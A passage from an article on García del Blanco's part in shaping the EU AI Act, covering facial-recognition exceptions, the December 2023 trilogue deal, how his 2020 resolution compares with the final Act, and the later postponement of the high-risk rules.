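- **Article 52** required companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake.
- **Article 69** encouraged voluntary codes of conduct for lower-risk AI.

Human oversight and transparency had been central to his 2020 report, so the division of work suited him. Karen Melchior, a Danish member of Renew, told the plenary that the Legal Affairs Committee had also secured more freedom for open-source developers, a right to an explanation of AI decisions and a right to challenge them.

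Kolaja said that software for supervising students during exams would count as high-risk. The final Act lists four high-risk uses in education: admissions, marking, placing students at a suitable level and detecting cheating in exams. In 2021 García del Blanco had wanted the list to cover all AI in education, so he got only the most important cases. Members reached these results together, so it is hard to credit him with any one of them.

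Durá describes him as "Parliament's negotiator" for the Legal Affairs Committee and writes that the Spanish Socialists took part in the talks with the Council through him. She is a party colleague, but her account is specific about the articles he handled, and the Spanish Chamber of Commerce's *Training Seminar* (2024) also calls him the committee's shadow rapporteur. He very likely took part in the trilogues on those articles, though it is less certain that he attended the last session in December 2023. Benifei and Tudorache led Parliament's side throughout.

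In the June 2023 debate, he said the Act had not come about by chance and named his own 2020 report and AIDA among the steps towards it. He called the text technically sound and hoped it would be a compass for other countries. He offered thanks and reassurance, and did not mention the main dispute of the day, over facial recognition.

### Facial recognition and the December 2023 deal

Remote biometric identification means identifying people from a distance by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database, usually through cameras and without their cooperation. The police can do this in real time, as a person walks through a station, or later from recorded footage.

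García del Blanco's 2020 resolution allowed public authorities to use the technology under conditions. A year later, Parliament took a harder position, adopting a report by Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of the S&D Group, that called for a permanent ban on automated recognition in public spaces. García del Blanco also spoke in the debate on that report, according to Parltrack.

The Commission's proposal was more permissive. It banned police from using real-time identification in public spaces, except to find victims and missing children, prevent attacks and locate suspects in serious crimes. In May 2023, the two committees in charge voted 84 to 7 for a draft that removed these exceptions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*.

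The EPP then tried to restore the exceptions in plenary. La Nación's *La Eurocámara aprueba negociar la primera ley sobre inteligencia artificial del mundo* (2023) reports that the Act's negotiators said this broke an agreement to add only what the groups had discussed. Jeroen Lenaers, a Dutch EPP member, defended the amendment with the case of a missing child, saying that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. The figure shows why speed matters, but it does not show that facial recognition would find a child in time.

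Earlier in the debate, Vitanov had spoken against the exceptions. He described a Pentagon test in which soldiers got past an AI system by turning somersaults or hiding under cardboard boxes, and argued that criminals would learn to avoid the cameras while innocent people would suffer. This is a fair point about suspects who know that the police are looking for them, but it does not apply to the case Lenaers raised, because an abducted child is not trying to hide.

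Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, made a stronger case against the exceptions. He expected them to spread from terrorists and missing children to other suspects, until everyone was under surveillance. Even a rare search needs cameras and software ready to scan every passer-by, and a city that has paid for them is tempted to use them more often.

Members rejected the EPP amendment. Parliament adopted its position, including the full ban, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

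García del Blanco was more cautious in public than his group. Santos Mayo's *AI, Culture and Future of the European Union* includes an interview with him from shortly before the final negotiations. In it, García del Blanco named biometric recognition as a particular danger to privacy and to people's control over their own image, and called for a preventive approach. That could mean a ban or strict conditions, and he did not say which he preferred.

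Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council, where the member states' governments meet, in the second half of 2023. Carme Artigas, a secretary of state in Pedro Sánchez's government, therefore led the Council's negotiators. They reached a deal late on Friday 8 December, after talks that began that Wednesday, and biometric surveillance was among the last obstacles, according to En Segundos' *Ley mundial regulará la inteligencia artificial* (2023).

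The PSOE thus had people on both sides. Its government spoke for member states that wanted the exceptions, while Juan Fernando López Aguilar, a PSOE member, chaired the Civil Liberties Committee. The Diplomat in Spain's *European Parliament hosts forum on legal safeguards for Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024) reports that he told a conference the committee had wanted to ban mass biometric recognition. But a presidency has to defend the position all the governments have agreed, so Artigas's role is poor evidence of what the PSOE itself wanted.

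Parliament gave up the full ban, as Biometric Update's *Real-time remote biometrics banned in EU with final green light* noted. Under the final Act, the police may use real-time identification to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

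Durá wrote that the police would always need a judge's permission. The Act is slightly looser because it also lets an independent administrative authority give permission, and in an emergency it lets the police start first and apply within 24 hours.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). García del Blanco presented it to the Spanish Chamber of Commerce three weeks later. The chamber's summary mentions the exceptions for trafficking victims, terrorist threats and criminals, but includes no criticism of them from him. He told the audience that 85% of the AI in use in the EU posed no significant risk to fundamental rights, which fits the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk.

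### The 2020 resolution and the final Act

The Spanish Chamber of Commerce account traces the Act back to a legislative initiative report of April 2020, the month of García del Blanco's draft. His draft could have had some influence, but the Commission had already proposed a risk-based approach in its white paper that February. Alberto de Gregorio, from the Commission's legal service, told the conference covered by The Diplomat in Spain that the proposal came from the Commission's own political priorities. *La propuesta de «Ley de inteligencia artificial» europea* (Presno Linera, 2023), a law article on the proposal's origin and development, includes a dedication to García del Blanco. The dedication suggests that at least one Spanish constitutional lawyer respected him, but it is little evidence of who shaped the proposal.

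Much of the 2020 structure reappears in the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the text that the European Parliament approved. It is a regulation, covers foreign companies whose systems people use in the EU, and applies most of its requirements to high-risk AI. Developers must make these systems accurate, secure and open to human control, and keep records to prove it. National authorities supervise them.

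The Madrid employer who buys American software to rank job applicants would again have to follow the rules. The Act's high-risk list includes recruitment, as well as software that monitors and evaluates existing staff, which the 2020 list did not include. A use no longer has to match a separate list of sectors to count as high-risk.

The Act exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that do only a narrow preparatory task. Kateřina Konečná, a Czech member of the Left, objected in the June 2023 debate that AI used to judge job applicants would not automatically count as high-risk. The final text partly meets her concern because the exemption never covers systems that profile people, as software that ranks applicants normally would.

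Applicants also have clearer rights than in 2020. The employer must tell them that it is using the system. If the ranking contributes to a rejection that seriously affects them, they can ask for an explanation of its role, and they can complain to the supervisory authority. Employers must inform staff before they bring high-risk AI into the workplace. The S&D Group's *Under S&D leadership, Europe paves the way towards human-centric Artificial Intelligence* says the group wanted employers to consult trade unions first and try to reach an agreement. The final Act does not require this.

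The Act's most important omission is the outside check Parliament wanted in 2020, when it proposed that a public supervisor assess and certify every high-risk system. Under the Act, the developer of hiring software assesses its own product, declares that it complies and enters it in an EU database. Outside bodies mainly check certain biometric systems, and products such as medical devices that already needed independent approval. Self-assessment is cheaper for small companies, but software that ranks women lower could be in use for a long time before anyone independent examines it.

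The 2020 principles for all AI have also lost their legal force. Parliament tried again in June 2023, with an article under which everyone covered by the Act would make their "best efforts" to follow six principles, including human oversight and fairness. In the final text, such principles appear only in a recital and as a basis for voluntary codes. This was a defeat in García del Blanco's own area, since ethical principles were part of the Legal Affairs Committee's work on the Act, according to Estrella Durá.

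The Act did not include his proposed agency either. It created an AI Office inside the Commission, which is closer to the compromise he accepted in 2020 than to his first draft. The Act does not cover military AI, which had been on the 2020 list, because defence and national security are mainly matters for the member states.

The Act restricts police use of facial recognition more than the 2020 resolution did, even with the exceptions that Parliament opposed. The resolution let public authorities use the technology for any "substantial public interest". But it barred private use, whereas the Act's ban covers only law enforcement, so the high-risk rules and data protection law govern its use in shops and stadiums.

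The Act has much stronger enforcement than the 2020 text, which set no fines and had no list of prohibited uses. It bans several uses, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images and, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, emotion recognition at work and in schools. A company that breaks these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

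The rules for general-purpose models are entirely new. The 2020 test of sector and use could have covered a recruitment tool built on a model like the one behind ChatGPT, but not the model itself, which can also write a poem or mark an essay.

The Act therefore puts duties on the model's developer. All general-purpose models need technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source ones. The most powerful models count as a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Their developers must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. García del Blanco told the Chamber of Commerce that generative AI had been especially controversial because it was so new when the Commission made its proposal.

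These rules cover copyright in more detail than the 2020 regulation, which only required respect for intellectual property in general terms. Developers of general-purpose models must have a policy for following EU copyright law, including authors' opt-outs, and publish a summary of their training data. In his work on music streaming, he wanted developers to have to ask authors first, but the rules do not require this.

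### After July 2024

García del Blanco's term ended in July 2024 and he did not return to Parliament. The PSOE won 20 seats in that June's election, as it had in 2019, so the same place on its list would have won him a seat again. It is unclear whether he chose to leave or the party did not offer him a place high enough to be elected.

His career since then is also unclear, with no known employer or public post. In May 2025 he was the guest on *The AI Act*, a 49-minute episode of The AI Coffee Podcast. The host introduced him as an expert in AI regulation, digital law and intellectual property. They discussed bias, copyright, what companies needed to know, and the balance between innovation and regulation. The episode's description lists these topics but includes none of his opinions, so it doesn't show whether his views had changed.

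In April 2024, near the end of his term, he expected the next Parliament to negotiate a directive on civil liability for harm caused by AI, a subject on which Voss had written the companion report in 2020. This has not happened, and in February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in full by mid-2026, according to the chamber's summary of his talk, but the timetable has also changed. In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the EU's digital laws, with support from France, Germany and technology companies, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high-risk applications*. In March 2026, Parliament supported a delay.

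The resulting amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to *El Consejo da luz verde al Ómnibus Digital sobre IA* (2026), a briefing by the law firm ECIJA. The amendment kept the risk-based structure and added bans on apps that create fake nude images of real people and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

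A shortage of technical standards was one of the main reasons for the delay. Companies need these standards to know, for example, how accurate a system must be or how to test it for bias. In the June 2023 debate, Voss had asked for the standards to be ready on time. García del Blanco is not known to have commented publicly on the postponement. Most of the Act's other rules already apply, but the Madrid employer and its American supplier have until December 2027 to meet the high-risk duties.
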